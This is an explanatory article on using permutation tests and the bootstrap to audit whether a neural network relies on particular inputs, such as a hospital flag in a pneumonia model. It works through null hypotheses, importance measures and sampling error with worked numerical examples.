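# Bootstrap and permutation tests for which inputs a neural network uses, and their value in safety audits

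## What a significance test for a network input is

A significance test for a neural network input checks whether the input's link to the network's output, or to the outcome the network predicts, is stronger than chance would readily produce. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, which software fits to example data. People usually can't tell from the fitted numbers which inputs matter, so those who check networks borrow tools from classical statistics. Two of these, the permutation test and the bootstrap, recompute a quantity thousands of times on rearranged or redrawn data.

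An auditor might check a model that estimates a patient's risk of pneumonia from age, blood tests and a flag for the hospital (1 for hospital A, 0 for hospital B). Two patients in the same condition should get the same estimate wherever they are treated. The auditor has the finished model and a set of patient records, and wants to know whether the model's output depends on the flag. Whether the flag carries information about who has pneumonia is a separate question.

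Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% were. Ranking patients by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test data. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it; guessing gives 0.5.) The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. These figures alone do not prove that the network relied on the hospital, but a further experiment gives stronger evidence. When the researchers made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other in the training data,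 performance rose on new images from those hospitals but not on images from Indiana.

More recent medical models show the same tendency. The 2025 paper *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* examined how ten models of tissue images represent those images internally. In nine of the ten, an image's 200 nearest neighbours in that representation depended more on the medical centre it came from than on the type of cancer.

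A developer can leave the flag out. *ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) does so in the released versions of its models, which predict from four hospital systems' records whether an antibiotic will work. These models are boosted decision trees, not neural networks, but the choice is the same. Leaving out the column removes only direct dependence on it. The X-ray networks had no hospital column either, yet a network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the source of an image did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and National Institutes of Health images.

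### The network, its loss and its data

A feedforward network passes numbers in one direction, from the inputs through one or more layers of intermediate "hidden" nodes to the output. For a network with one hidden layer, McInerney and Burke (2026), in *Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks*, give a formula that works in two steps. For case $i$, hidden node $k$ first turns the inputs into a value $h_{ik}$, and the output node then combines those values into the prediction $\hat y_i$:

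$$h_{ik}=\phi_h\Bigl(\omega_{0k}+\sum_{j=1}^{p}\omega_{jk}\,x_{ij}\Bigr),\qquad \hat y_i=\phi_o\Bigl(\gamma_0+\sum_{k=1}^{q}\gamma_k\,h_{ik}\Bigr)$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the value of input $j$ for case $i$, and $\omega_{0k}$ is the intercept of hidden node $k$, a constant it adds regardless of the inputs. The weight $\omega_{jk}$ connects input $j$ to hidden node $k$, the weight $\gamma_k$ connects that node to the output, and $\gamma_0$ is the output's intercept. The function $\phi_h$ is often the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The outer function $\phi_o$ is typically logistic when the output is a probability, and leaves the sum unchanged when the output is a quantity such as a cost. With $p$ inputs and $q$ hidden nodes, the network has $(p+2)q+1$ weights, including intercepts.

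A made-up network has two inputs, standardised age and the hospital flag, and two hidden nodes, giving it nine weights. The first hidden node computes the logistic function of $-1 + \text{age} + 2\times\text{flag}$, and the second computes the logistic function of $0.5\times\text{age}$. The output is the logistic function of $-2 + 3\times\text{first node} + \text{second node}$. For a patient of average age (0 on the standardised scale) at hospital B, the nodes take the values 0.27 and 0.50, and the predicted risk is 0.33. Changing the flag from 0 to 1 raises the first node to 0.73 and the predicted risk to 0.67.

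An auditor can see that this network uses the flag for this patient without a significance test. The auditor needs statistics to draw conclusions about patients who are not in the file, or about what other networks trained on similar data would do. Much of the confusion in this subject comes from mixing up these aims.

Small neural networks remain common for data in tables, although most famous networks have many layers. McInerney and Burke cite a 2026 review of 430 analyses that compared neural networks with another flexible kind of regression. Of the studies that reported the number of layers, 70% used a single hidden layer.

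Training means adjusting the weights to make a loss small, where the loss is a number that measures how far the predictions lie from the true outcomes $y_i$. For quantities the usual loss is the squared error, $\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2$. For yes-or-no outcomes it is the cross-entropy:

$$-\sum_i \bigl[\,y_i\log \hat y_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-\hat y_i)\,\bigr]$$

A patient who has pneumonia adds 0.41 to this sum if the network predicted a risk of 0.67, and 1.10 if it predicted 0.33.

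A flexible network can also fit chance patterns in its training data, so its loss on that data understates its loss on new cases. Researchers therefore set some cases aside. Zech and colleagues used 70% of their Mount Sinai and National Institutes of Health patients for training and 10% for choosing settings, and kept 20% as held-out data for measuring performance. They split by patient rather than by image, as did Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, because records of the same person resemble each other, and a held-out record would hardly be new if the network had trained on another from that person. Even then, the results support conclusions only about cases of the same kind. In 21 comparisons from the antibiotic project, splitting the records by date instead of at random lowered the AUC by about 0.04 on average.

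### Null hypothesis, p-value, type I error rate and power

A test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that some effect is zero. Here, the null hypothesis is that the output is unrelated to the hospital flag. The analyst picks a test statistic, a single number that tends to be large when the null hypothesis is false, such as the difference in average predicted risk between the two hospitals. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. The calculation also assumes everything else in the statistical model, including that nobody picked this analysis because of its result, and a small p-value does not identify which assumption failed. Textbooks tend to omit this caveat, but Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) insist on it in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*.

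A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true, and a p-value does not measure the size of an effect. Wasserstein and Lazar make both points in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, which the American Statistical Association issued in 2016.

Analysts who need a yes-or-no answer choose a cut-off α in advance, commonly 0.05, and reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below it. The type I error rate is how often a test rejects the null hypothesis when it is true, and a valid test keeps this rate at or below α. The rate describes many uses of the test, not the chance that a particular rejection is wrong. As Greenland and colleagues point out, an auditor who has rejected a true null hypothesis is certain to be wrong.

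The power of a test is how often it rejects a false null hypothesis. It depends on the size of the real effect and the number of cases. Study designers commonly aim for 80% power. If two auditors test a model that depends on the hospital, each with a separate sample and 80% power, both will detect the dependence only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). In 32% of such pairs, one auditor will report a problem and the other will not.

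A significance test compares one input's statistic with the values it would take if the null hypothesis held, so the result concerns that input alone. Many software tools instead rank inputs by an importance score. As Mandel and Barnett (2023) observe in *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, such a ranking can be read only relative to the other inputs, so some input always comes first, even if none matters.

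### The permutation test

Suppose the auditor has predicted risks for six held-out patients. The risks are 0.62, 0.71 and 0.80 for the three from hospital A, and 0.35, 0.41 and 0.50 for the three from hospital B. The averages are 0.71 and 0.42, a difference of 0.29.

If the flag were a meaningless label, any three of the six patients would be equally likely to carry it. There are 20 ways to choose three patients from six, so the auditor can compute the difference in averages for every possible split. The actual split gives the largest difference. The second-largest, 0.21, comes from swapping the patients with 0.62 and 0.50. Only the actual split gives a difference at least as large as the observed one, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

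An auditor who would have been equally troubled by higher risks at hospital B needs a two-sided test. Swapping the two groups gives −0.29, so two of the 20 splits are at least as extreme as the observed one, and the p-value is 0.10. With three patients on each side, no data could make a two-sided test significant at the 5% level, so its power is zero. Five patients on each side allow 252 splits, which is enough for a two-sided test to reach that level.

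The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the values would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) treat the permutation test as a test of exchangeability. They prove that when exchangeability holds, the p-value is at most α with probability at most α, for any level α and any statistic the analyst chose beforehand.

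Suppose hospital A has older patients, and the network uses age but ignores the flag. Predicted risks will still be higher at hospital A, so the outputs are not exchangeable between the hospitals and the test will correctly reject. An auditor who concludes from this that the network uses the flag will be wrong. Comparing two groups of outputs illustrates how a permutation test works, but it is a poor way to find out which inputs a network depends on.

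Exchangeability can also fail because of how the analyst makes the rearranged copies. Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Monte Carlo testing*, study copies made by a chain of small random changes to the real data. If the chain stops too early, the copies remain dependent on the original, and the type I error rate can be far above α. For one class of these procedures, they prove that the error rate never exceeds 2α. Full random shuffles of exchangeable data do not have this problem.

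### Random shuffles, and why the p-value is never zero

With 500 patients at each hospital the number of possible splits has 300 digits. The analyst instead draws a manageable number $B$ of random shuffles, counts those whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one, and computes

$$p=\frac{1+\text{count}}{1+B}$$

If 4 of 999 shuffles equal or exceed the observed value, p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) describes a student who timed the commercials in ten half-hours of basic cable television and ten of premium channels, and found 2.34 minutes more on the basic ones. Of 9,999 random relabellings, 44 gave a larger difference and 5 an equal one, so the one-sided p-value was (44 + 5 + 1)/(9,999 + 1) = 0.005.

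The added 1 counts the observed data, which are one of the possible arrangements and always at least as extreme as themselves. The p-value from B shuffles therefore cannot be below 1/(1 + B). A result reported as p = 0 from 999 shuffles should be p = 0.001.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, calculated the type I error rate when analysts use the plain proportion, count/$B$, as the p-value. In the simplest setting, with 100 simulated data sets and a cut-off of 0.05, the true rate is 6/101, or 5.9%. With 20 data sets it is 9.5%. The problem gets worse as the number of tests grows. In their genetics example, 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes would yield about 30 p-values of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them. An auditor who screens thousands of inputs has the same problem. The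 plain proportion is still used, including in the network test that Mandel and Barnett propose.

A p-value from random shuffles also varies from run to run, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/B}$ for $B$ shuffles. At p = 0.005 and 999 shuffles, the standard deviation is about 0.002, so a second run might well give 0.003 or 0.007. Hesterberg considers 999 shuffles enough for a quick demonstration and recommends 9,999 for professional work.

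### The bootstrap

A permutation test yields a p-value, but an auditor will usually also want to know how large the effect is and how precise the estimate of it is. The statistician Bradley Efron invented the bootstrap, which estimates that precision by treating the sample as if it were the population.

The ten half-hours of basic cable in Hesterberg's example averaged 9.21 minutes of commercials. To estimate how much the mean of another sample of ten might differ, Hesterberg drew ten values at random from the original ten, putting each back before drawing the next. One such resample might contain the 11.02-minute half-hour twice, the 6.95-minute one not at all and the rest once each, giving a mean of 9.61. Hesterberg repeated the draw 10,000 times. The standard deviation of the 10,000 means, called the bootstrap standard error, was 0.42 minutes. The middle 95% of the means ran from 8.38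 to 9.99, which is the percentile confidence interval. The 95% means that, if the method's assumptions hold, about 95% of the intervals it produces over many samples should contain the true mean.

The same procedure, applied to each group separately, gave an interval from 0.87 to 3.84 minutes for the difference between the two kinds of channel. Shuffling the labels forces the null hypothesis to hold, so the shuffled differences centre on zero. Bootstrap resampling keeps the original labels, so its differences centre on the observed 2.34 minutes.

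For the same reason, the bootstrap cannot improve the estimate itself. If the ten half-hours were unusual, every resample is drawn from the same unusual data, and taking more resamples does not help. Resampling should also match how the data arose, so an auditor with several records per patient should resample patients, keeping each patient's records together. In small samples, the percentile interval is too narrow. With ten cases, the bootstrap standard error of a mean is about 5% too small. For strongly skewed data, Hesterberg estimates that the percentile interval becomes reasonably accurate only at a sample size of nearly 2,400.

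## Whether to test the model's use of an input or its relevance to the outcome

An auditor can compute a permutation p-value or a bootstrap interval for almost any quantity, so the auditor has to choose the quantity first. "Does the hospital flag matter?" can mean whether the output of one fixed, trained network depends on the flag (model use), or whether the flag carries information about who has pneumonia beyond what the other inputs carry (relevance to the outcome). A network can use an irrelevant input or ignore a relevant one.

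### Six null hypotheses

Let $X_j$ be the input being tested, $X_{-j}$ all the other inputs, $Y$ the true outcome and $f$ the trained network. $L$ is the loss on one case, and $E$ is the average over the population of cases. At least six null hypotheses express the idea that $X_j$ does not matter.

The plainest is that changing the input never changes the output. In symbols, some function $g$ of the other inputs agrees with the network everywhere:

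$$f(x_j,x_{-j})=g(x_{-j})\quad\text{for all } x$$

To measure how far a network departs from this, the analyst replaces the input by $X_j'$, its value in another randomly chosen case, and averages the squared change in output:

$$E\bigl[(f(X_j',X_{-j})-f(X_j,X_{-j}))^2\bigr]$$

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) use half this quantity in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* and note that it is zero exactly when the model does not depend on the input. The formula does not include the true outcome, so an auditor needs only some realistic inputs and permission to query the network.

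The next hypothesis concerns accuracy. It holds that shuffling the input across cases does not raise the loss. The rise is the input's permutation importance:

$$E\bigl[L(Y,f(X_j',X_{-j}))\bigr]-E\bigl[L(Y,f(X))\bigr]$$

Free shuffling may give a child the blood pressure of a pensioner. Conditional permutation avoids this by drawing a value $\tilde X_j$ from the cases whose other inputs are the same, without regard to the outcome. In practice few cases match exactly, so the analyst has to model the distribution. The hypothesis is again that the loss does not rise, with $\tilde X_j$ in place of $X_j'$:

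$$E\bigl[L(Y,f(\tilde X_j,X_{-j}))\bigr]-E\bigl[L(Y,f(X))\bigr]=0$$

The analyst can estimate all these quantities with a fixed-model test, one that queries the trained network without retraining it. A refit test trains further networks. It suits the hypothesis that the best model without the input is no worse than the present one:

$$\min_g E\bigl[L(Y,g(X_{-j}))\bigr]-E\bigl[L(Y,f(X))\bigr]\le 0$$

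Papers differ on which loss to subtract. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the loss of the model at hand, as this formula does. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) subtracts the loss of the best model that has all the inputs, which may be lower than that of the model at hand.

A scientist's hypothesis usually leaves the network out altogether. It states that the outcome is independent of the input given the other inputs:

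$$P(Y\mid X_j,X_{-j})=P(Y\mid X_{-j})$$

Finally, an analyst who can open the network may test whether the input's weights are zero. For a network with one hidden layer of $q$ nodes, this means

$$\omega_{j1}=\omega_{j2}=\dots=\omega_{jq}=0$$

If all the weights on an input's outgoing connections are zero, the network cannot use that input, but non-zero weights do not prove that it does. Suppose two hidden nodes have identical incoming weights, and the output node multiplies one by 3 and the other by −3. Their contributions always cancel, so an input connected only to these two nodes has no effect on the output.

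### One example with six answers

Suppose the outcome equals one input, $Y=X_1$, and the network outputs $0.5X_1+0.5X_2$. The inputs could be two blood tests that measure nearly the same substance. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.95. The auditor asks whether $X_2$ matters.

Under free shuffling, the new value $X_2'$ is independent of the old one, so the average of $(X_2'-X_2)^2$ is 1 + 1 = 2. The output changes by half the difference, so its mean squared change is 0.5² × 2 = 0.50.

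Conditional replacement changes the input much less. Among patients with the same $X_1$, the second test has variance 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. Two independent draws from that distribution have a mean squared difference of 2 × 0.0975 = 0.195, so the mean squared change in output is 0.25 × 0.195, or about 0.049.

The network's original error is $X_1-(0.5X_1+0.5X_2)=0.5(X_1-X_2)$. Since the average of $(X_1-X_2)^2$ is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.10, the mean squared error is 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025. After free shuffling, the error becomes $0.5(X_1-X_2')$, and its mean square is 0.25 × 2 = 0.50. Shuffling therefore raises the mean squared error by 0.475.

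The rise is slightly smaller than the change in output. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the two are equal for squared error when the model predicts perfectly, and this network does not. In general, writing $f'$ for the output after replacement,

$$\text{rise in squared error}=E[(f'-f)^2]-2\,E[(Y-f)(f'-f)]$$

The last term is positive when the replacement tends to move outputs towards the true outcome. Under free shuffling it is 0.025, which gives 0.50 − 0.025 = 0.475. Under conditional replacement it is about 0.049, the same size as the change in output, so the rise is exactly zero. This also follows without the arithmetic, because the outcome is $X_1$ and the replacement $\tilde X_2$ has the same relation to $X_1$ as the real $X_2$ had, which leaves the distribution of the errors unchanged.

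The best model without $X_2$ uses $X_1$ as its prediction and makes no errors, so refitting lowers the squared error by 0.025. Once $X_1$ is known, $X_2$ adds no information about the outcome, so the independence hypothesis is true. The weight hypothesis is false because the weight on $X_2$ is 0.5.

Repeating the calculations for $X_1$ gives a useful comparison:

| Quantity | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
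| Mean squared change in output, free shuffling | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean squared change in output, conditional replacement | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Rise in squared error, free shuffling | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| Rise in squared error, conditional replacement | 0.0975 | 0 |
| Change in squared error, best refit without the input | +0.0725 | −0.025 |
| Outcome independent of the input, given the other input | no | yes |
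| Weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The network treats the two inputs identically, so only the rows that involve the outcome, and not those about its output or weights, can distinguish them.

### What an auditor, a scientist and a developer need

An auditor who wants to know whether this network uses $X_2$ needs to measure the change in output. If a rule forbade the use of $X_2$, the conditional loss and the refit would both suggest that the network complied, although half of its total weight is on that input.

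Whether the auditor should report 0.50 or 0.049 depends on which cases are of concern. For a patient with an average first test, a second test two standard deviations above average is more than six times the usual spread for such patients from its expected value. Free shuffling often produces such combinations. The 0.50 figure is informative if users could feed the network any combination of values, but 0.049 is closer to the truth for ordinary patients.

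The scientist wants to know whether the second test provides any information about the disease that the first does not, and it does not. The network is at most a tool for answering that question.

A developer deciding whether to stop paying for the second test needs the refit, which shows that accuracy would improve by 0.025 without the test. If the developer is instead worried that the test's column might get scrambled in production, the relevant number is 0.475.

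In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) tested a similar choice for Shapley values, which divide a single prediction among the inputs. One version breaks the correlation between inputs and credits only those the model uses. The other keeps the correlation and lets correlated inputs share credit. The researchers trained a model of loan defaults and let each applicant set up to ten inputs to their average values, starting with those ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from the version that breaks the correlation.

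For a scientific question, the version that keeps the correlation did better. When the researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, it recovered more of the 40 at every position in the ranking. It also assigned importance to body mass index in a mortality model that did not have body mass index as an input. That could be useful to a scientist, since the index is correlated with inputs the model does have, but an auditor would be wrong to report it as direct use.

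Accuracy alone is little evidence of which inputs a model uses. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) distinguish how much one model relies on an input from the range of reliance among all models that predict well. In the example, linear models with a squared error of at most 0.025 can have any weight on $X_2$ from −0.51 to 0.51. The example's network is close to the upper end of that range, and a model that ignores $X_2$ is more accurate. An auditor therefore can't infer how one network uses an input by examining another that performs equally well.

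Even for one fixed model, whether an input affects the prediction can depend on what else stays the same when that input changes. *CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2025) describes a model that predicts loan defaults from inputs including an applicant's location and commuting distance. A new policy forbids the use of location, and the developer removes its influence, so changing the location alone no longer affects the prediction. But when an applicant moves house, the commuting distance changes too, and so does the predicted risk.

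If the policy covers this indirect route, the auditor has to change both inputs together. That requires a declared list of which inputs follow from which. In Mazhar and Galhotra's benchmark experiments, tests that changed only the forbidden input passed every model in which that input's influence remained only through other inputs. For the hospital flag, the auditor usually wants to change only the flag, because the aim is to compare the same patient at two hospitals.

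### Why two queries can settle whether a model ignores an input

A trained network is usually deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same output. The hypothesis that it ignores an input covers every possible case, so a single counterexample refutes it. In the example, the network outputs 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and 1 for (0, 2). Only $X_2$ differs, so the network uses $X_2$. This proof doesn't require calculating a p-value or controlling type I error. Changing one patient's flag in the made-up hospital network gave the same kind of proof.

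Two equal outputs don't prove that the network ignores an input, because it may respond to that input at other values. But for most networks, the hypothesis that an input is ignored is hardly worth testing. Ordinary training almost never leaves a weight at exactly zero or makes several weights cancel perfectly, so the network will depend at least slightly on nearly every input. An auditor learns more by measuring how much and how often the output changes.

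To measure the size of the effect, Mazhar and Galhotra average the absolute change over the cases and compare the average with a tolerance, the largest effect the auditor has decided in advance to accept. The absolute value matters because increases and decreases can cancel, as they do in the example, where the signed changes average zero.

For the frequency, theoretical computer science has a ready definition. *The influence lower bound via query elimination* (2011) uses it for functions of independent inputs. The influence of input $i$ is the probability that the output changes when a fresh random value replaces that input:

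$$\Pr[f(X)\neq f(X^{i})]$$

Here $X^i$ is the case after the replacement. The definition works best for decisions, since a continuous output nearly always changes a little. Suppose a clinic treats every patient for whom the example's network gives an output above zero. The decision flips when the output changes sign, which happens with probability $\arccos(r)/\pi$ if the outputs before and after replacement are normal with mean zero and correlation $r$. With free shuffling, $r$ is 0.70 and the decision flips for 25% of patients. With conditional replacement, $r$ is 0.975 and the decision flips for 7%.

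The auditor usually has only a sample of cases and wants to draw conclusions about future ones, so these averages and frequencies have sampling error. In the example, the squared changes under free shuffling have a standard deviation of about 0.71. With 200 independent cases, the estimate of 0.50 has a standard error of 0.71/√200 = 0.05, and a 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.4 to 0.6. If the file contains every case of interest, and the auditor can query the model on each one with the flag set both ways, the auditor can calculate the averages and frequencies exactly and needs no test.

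Rare dependence is harder to detect. If a network used the flag for only one patient in a thousand, a random sample of 200 would have a probability of 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%, of including no such patient. In that case, all 200 changes would be exactly zero, so every bootstrap resample would also contain only zeros and the interval would have zero width.

Loss-based measures add uncertainty because outcomes are partly random. Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2026), in *AICO*, treat the trained model as fixed and test whether masking an input (replacing it with a fixed reference value such as its mean) raises the loss of the median case. Their null hypothesis is about a population of cases, so two queries cannot refute it. Sampling uncertainty also arises if the model's output is random, or if the auditor wants to know how other networks trained on similar data would behave.

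### Sorting importance measures by what they are zero for

Many importance measures are now in use, and their scores are on different scales. Raskutti and colleagues therefore classify measures by what a score of zero is meant to say about an input. They distinguish five kinds of irrelevance:

- functional: the prediction function does not depend on the input;
- marginal: the outcome is independent of the input when nothing else is known;
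- conditional: the outcome is independent of the input given the other inputs;
- risk-based: the best model without the input is as good as the best model with it;
- causal: intervening to change the input would not change the outcome.

In the two-input example, $X_2$ is irrelevant in the conditional and risk-based senses but relevant in the functional and marginal senses. Raskutti and colleagues give a more extreme version in which $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$ and the function again adds half of each. Each input is then redundant given the other, but the function depends on both.

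Conversely, an input can be relevant in the conditional sense but not in the marginal sense. Suppose an alarm sounds when exactly one of two independent fair coins lands heads. Knowing how one coin landed does not change the probability that the alarm sounds, but the two results together determine whether it does.

A predictive analysis can also miss a causal effect. If a drug affects an outcome only by lowering blood pressure, a record of the patient's blood pressure makes the drug redundant for prediction, even though giving the drug still changes the outcome.

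Raskutti and colleagues also prove that the risk-based and conditional senses agree if the class of models is rich enough to contain the true relationship and the loss is lowest only when a model predicts the whole distribution of the outcome correctly. Squared error is lowest when a model predicts the correct average, so it can miss an input that affects only how widely outcomes vary.

In their example of a model class that is too limited, $X_1$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and both $X_2$ and the outcome equal $X_1^2$. $X_2$ adds no information once $X_1$ is known, but without $X_2$ the best linear model can only predict the average outcome, and its squared error rises from 0 to 0.089. A developer who refits only linear models would be right to keep $X_2$, but a scientist would be wrong to take the result as evidence that $X_2$ carries extra information.

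The functional and conditional senses agree if the inputs determine the outcome exactly, no input is redundant, and the function that generates the outcome satisfies some regularity conditions. This theorem does not help an auditor much, because it concerns that function and not the trained network. In the two-input example, the function that generates the outcome is $X_1$, which ignores $X_2$, but the trained network is a different function.

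In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) propose that any importance measure should be zero exactly when the input is irrelevant to the outcome given the other inputs. They treat a trained model as an estimate of the best possible predictor, which for squared error is the average outcome given the inputs. They prove that, for this predictor, refitting without an input raises squared error by half as much as conditional replacement does. In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) likewise treat the two methods as ways to estimate the same population quantity.

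In the example, the rule holds for the best predictor, which is $X_1$ itself. Removing $X_1$ raises the predictor's squared error by 0.0975, and conditional replacement of $X_1$ raises it by 0.195, twice as much. The rule fails for the actual network, where the two increases are 0.0725 and 0.0975. Du and colleagues call a measure statistical if it describes the population and algorithmic if it describes one fitted predictor. The theorem is about statistical importance rather than the algorithmic importance that an auditor asks about.

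The choice of measure also changes the results. In one of Raskutti and colleagues' simulations, six of 18 inputs formed three highly correlated pairs, and the outcome depended on both members of each pair. Permutation importance gave these six inputs high scores. Refitting without one input at a time gave them low scores that were hard to distinguish from those of the 12 irrelevant inputs, because the remaining member of each pair carried much the same information as the one removed.

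The researchers found a similar disagreement in a model that classified 461 tumour samples. The protein beta-catenin scored highly on integrated gradients, a method that adds up the output's sensitivity to an input along a path from a reference case. A test for conditional irrelevance did not detect the protein.

Only experiments can show how far a trained network departs from the best predictor. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that training filters out irrelevant inputs, so they reject Ewald and colleagues' view that permutation importance is unsuited to detecting conditional irrelevance. In Reyero Lobo and colleagues' simulations, which used 5,000 cases and a correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring inputs, irrelevant inputs had an importance close to zero in neural networks and other models, even under free shuffling.

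Ewald and colleagues trained a linear model with interactions on data in which two inputs were almost exact copies of each other and were unrelated to the outcome. The model explained 99.7% of the variance in held-out data, yet it contained the term $0.36x_1-0.36x_2$. On unshuffled data the two parts nearly cancelled, so the term barely reduced accuracy. Shuffling either input broke the cancellation and showed that the model used both.

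## Testing a trained network by shuffling or masking one input

In a fixed-model test, the analyst alters one input in the held-out cases, reruns the network on them and compares the new results with the original ones. Methods differ in what they replace the input with and in what they compare.

### The shuffle test

Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, trace permutation importance to Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. It began as a score, but the same shuffles also yield a test. For the hospital flag, the steps are:

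1. Compute the network's average loss on the held-out patients, $T_0$.
2. Shuffle the flag's column across patients, leaving the outcomes and all other inputs in place.
3. Run the network on the altered patients and compute the new average loss, $T_b$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh shuffles until there are $B$ shuffled losses.
5. Count the shuffles with $T_b\le T_0$ and compute $p=(1+\text{count})/(1+B)$.

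The p-value is based on the number of shuffles with a loss equal to or lower than the real loss, because an unusually low real loss is evidence against the null hypothesis. If the real loss is 0.412 and 7 of 999 shuffles give 0.412 or less, p = (7 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.008.

The p-value is exact for one null hypothesis, that the input is independent of the outcome and the other inputs taken together:

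$$X_j \;\text{is independent of}\; (Y, X_{-j})$$

If this holds, every way of pairing the flags with the rest of the patients' records is equally likely. The network is the same for every pairing because it was trained on other patients. The real loss is therefore exchangeable with the shuffled losses. This is true for any number of cases and any network, good or bad.

This hypothesis is about the data, and it can be false even when the flag has no bearing on the disease, for instance because one hospital has older patients. In the earlier two-input example, where the outcome equals $X_1$ and the network outputs $0.5X_1+0.5X_2$, shuffling the redundant $X_2$ raises the squared error from 0.025 to 0.50, so the p-value will be tiny. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns that shuffling can mislead badly when inputs depend on each other.

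The hypothesis can also be true when the network relies on the input. Suppose a network makes a good prediction and then adds to it half the value of a column of pure noise. The noise is independent of everything else, so a test at the 5% level will reject the hypothesis in at most 5% of uses, no matter how many cases the auditor has. Tansey, Veitch and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *The Holdout Randomization Test* that a poor model may use an input unrelated to the outcome, and they regard interpreting the model as a separate problem from theirs.

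Their test uses conditional replacement in step 2, so the null hypothesis becomes that the outcome is independent of the input given the other inputs. The p-value remains valid even if an adversary picked the network, although a bad network may leave the test with no power. This validity requires the true distribution of the input given the others, which the analyst must estimate in practice.

A small p-value from either test implies that the network uses the input. If the network ignored it, every replacement would leave the loss unchanged, so the count would equal $B$ and p would be 1. But two queries would have been enough to show this. A large p-value does not show that the network ignores the input.

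### Shuffling noise and sampling error

Analysts often repeat the shuffle many times and average the rise in loss to get a score. More shuffles make the score more stable, which can make it look more precise than it is, because every shuffle rearranges the same cases. Repeating the shuffle cannot show how much the score would change with different cases.

The two-input example allows an exact comparison. For one shuffle of $X_2$ the squared terms cancel, and the importance score reduces to

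$$0.5\,\bigl(\overline{x_1x_2}-\overline{x_1x_2'}\bigr)$$

Here the bars are averages over the held-out cases and $x_2'$ is the shuffled value. Shuffling affects only the second average. With 200 cases, the score varies between shuffles with a standard deviation of about 0.035, and averaging 30 shuffles reduces this noise to 0.006. The first average depends only on which 200 cases the auditor has, and it makes the score vary by about 0.049 between samples.

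The total error is therefore 0.060 with one shuffle and 0.049 with 30. It would still be 0.049 with 1,000 shuffles, but would fall to 0.016 with 2,000 cases and 30 shuffles. In simulations that used the true formula in place of a trained model, Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, likewise found that the spread of the importance scores hardly changed with the number of shuffles and fell as the number of cases grew.

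Popular software can make these two errors easy to confuse. *Permutation feature importance*, in scikit-learn's user guide, shuffles each input 30 times and lists those whose average importance is more than two standard deviations above zero. In its example model of diabetes progression, blood pressure qualifies with an importance of 0.088 ± 0.033. The 0.033 is the standard deviation across individual shuffles of one validation set, so it leaves out sampling error. The rule is a reasonable screen, but it doesn't establish a type I error rate.

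Merrick (2019), in *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance*, gives one confidence interval for the cases in the file, based on the spread of scores between shuffles, and another for generalising to future cases, based on the spread between cases. Neither interval includes the variation between networks trained on different data. As *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) explains, capturing that variation requires several model fits, and an auditor of one network can do without it.

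### Tests on per-case differences in loss

To test whether replacing an input raises this network's loss in the population, the analyst needs one number per case:

1. For each held-out case, compute the loss with the real input and the loss with the replacement. Their difference is $d_i=L(y_i,f(\tilde x_i))-L(y_i,f(x_i))$, where $\tilde x_i$ is the altered case.
2. If there are several replacements per case, average their differences within the case.
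3. Compute the mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s_d$ of the $N$ differences, and then $t=\bar d/(s_d/\sqrt N)$.
4. With a large sample, reject at the 5% level if $t$ exceeds 1.645.

The null hypothesis is now that the average difference in loss is zero or negative for this particular network. Ewald and colleagues describe a test by Watson and Wright that likewise compares losses case by case, but uses replacement values that preserve the input's relationship to the other inputs.

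Step 2 prevents the common mistake of treating 200 cases with 30 shuffles each as 6,000 independent observations. This mistake makes the standard error shrink with every extra shuffle, even though no new cases have been added.

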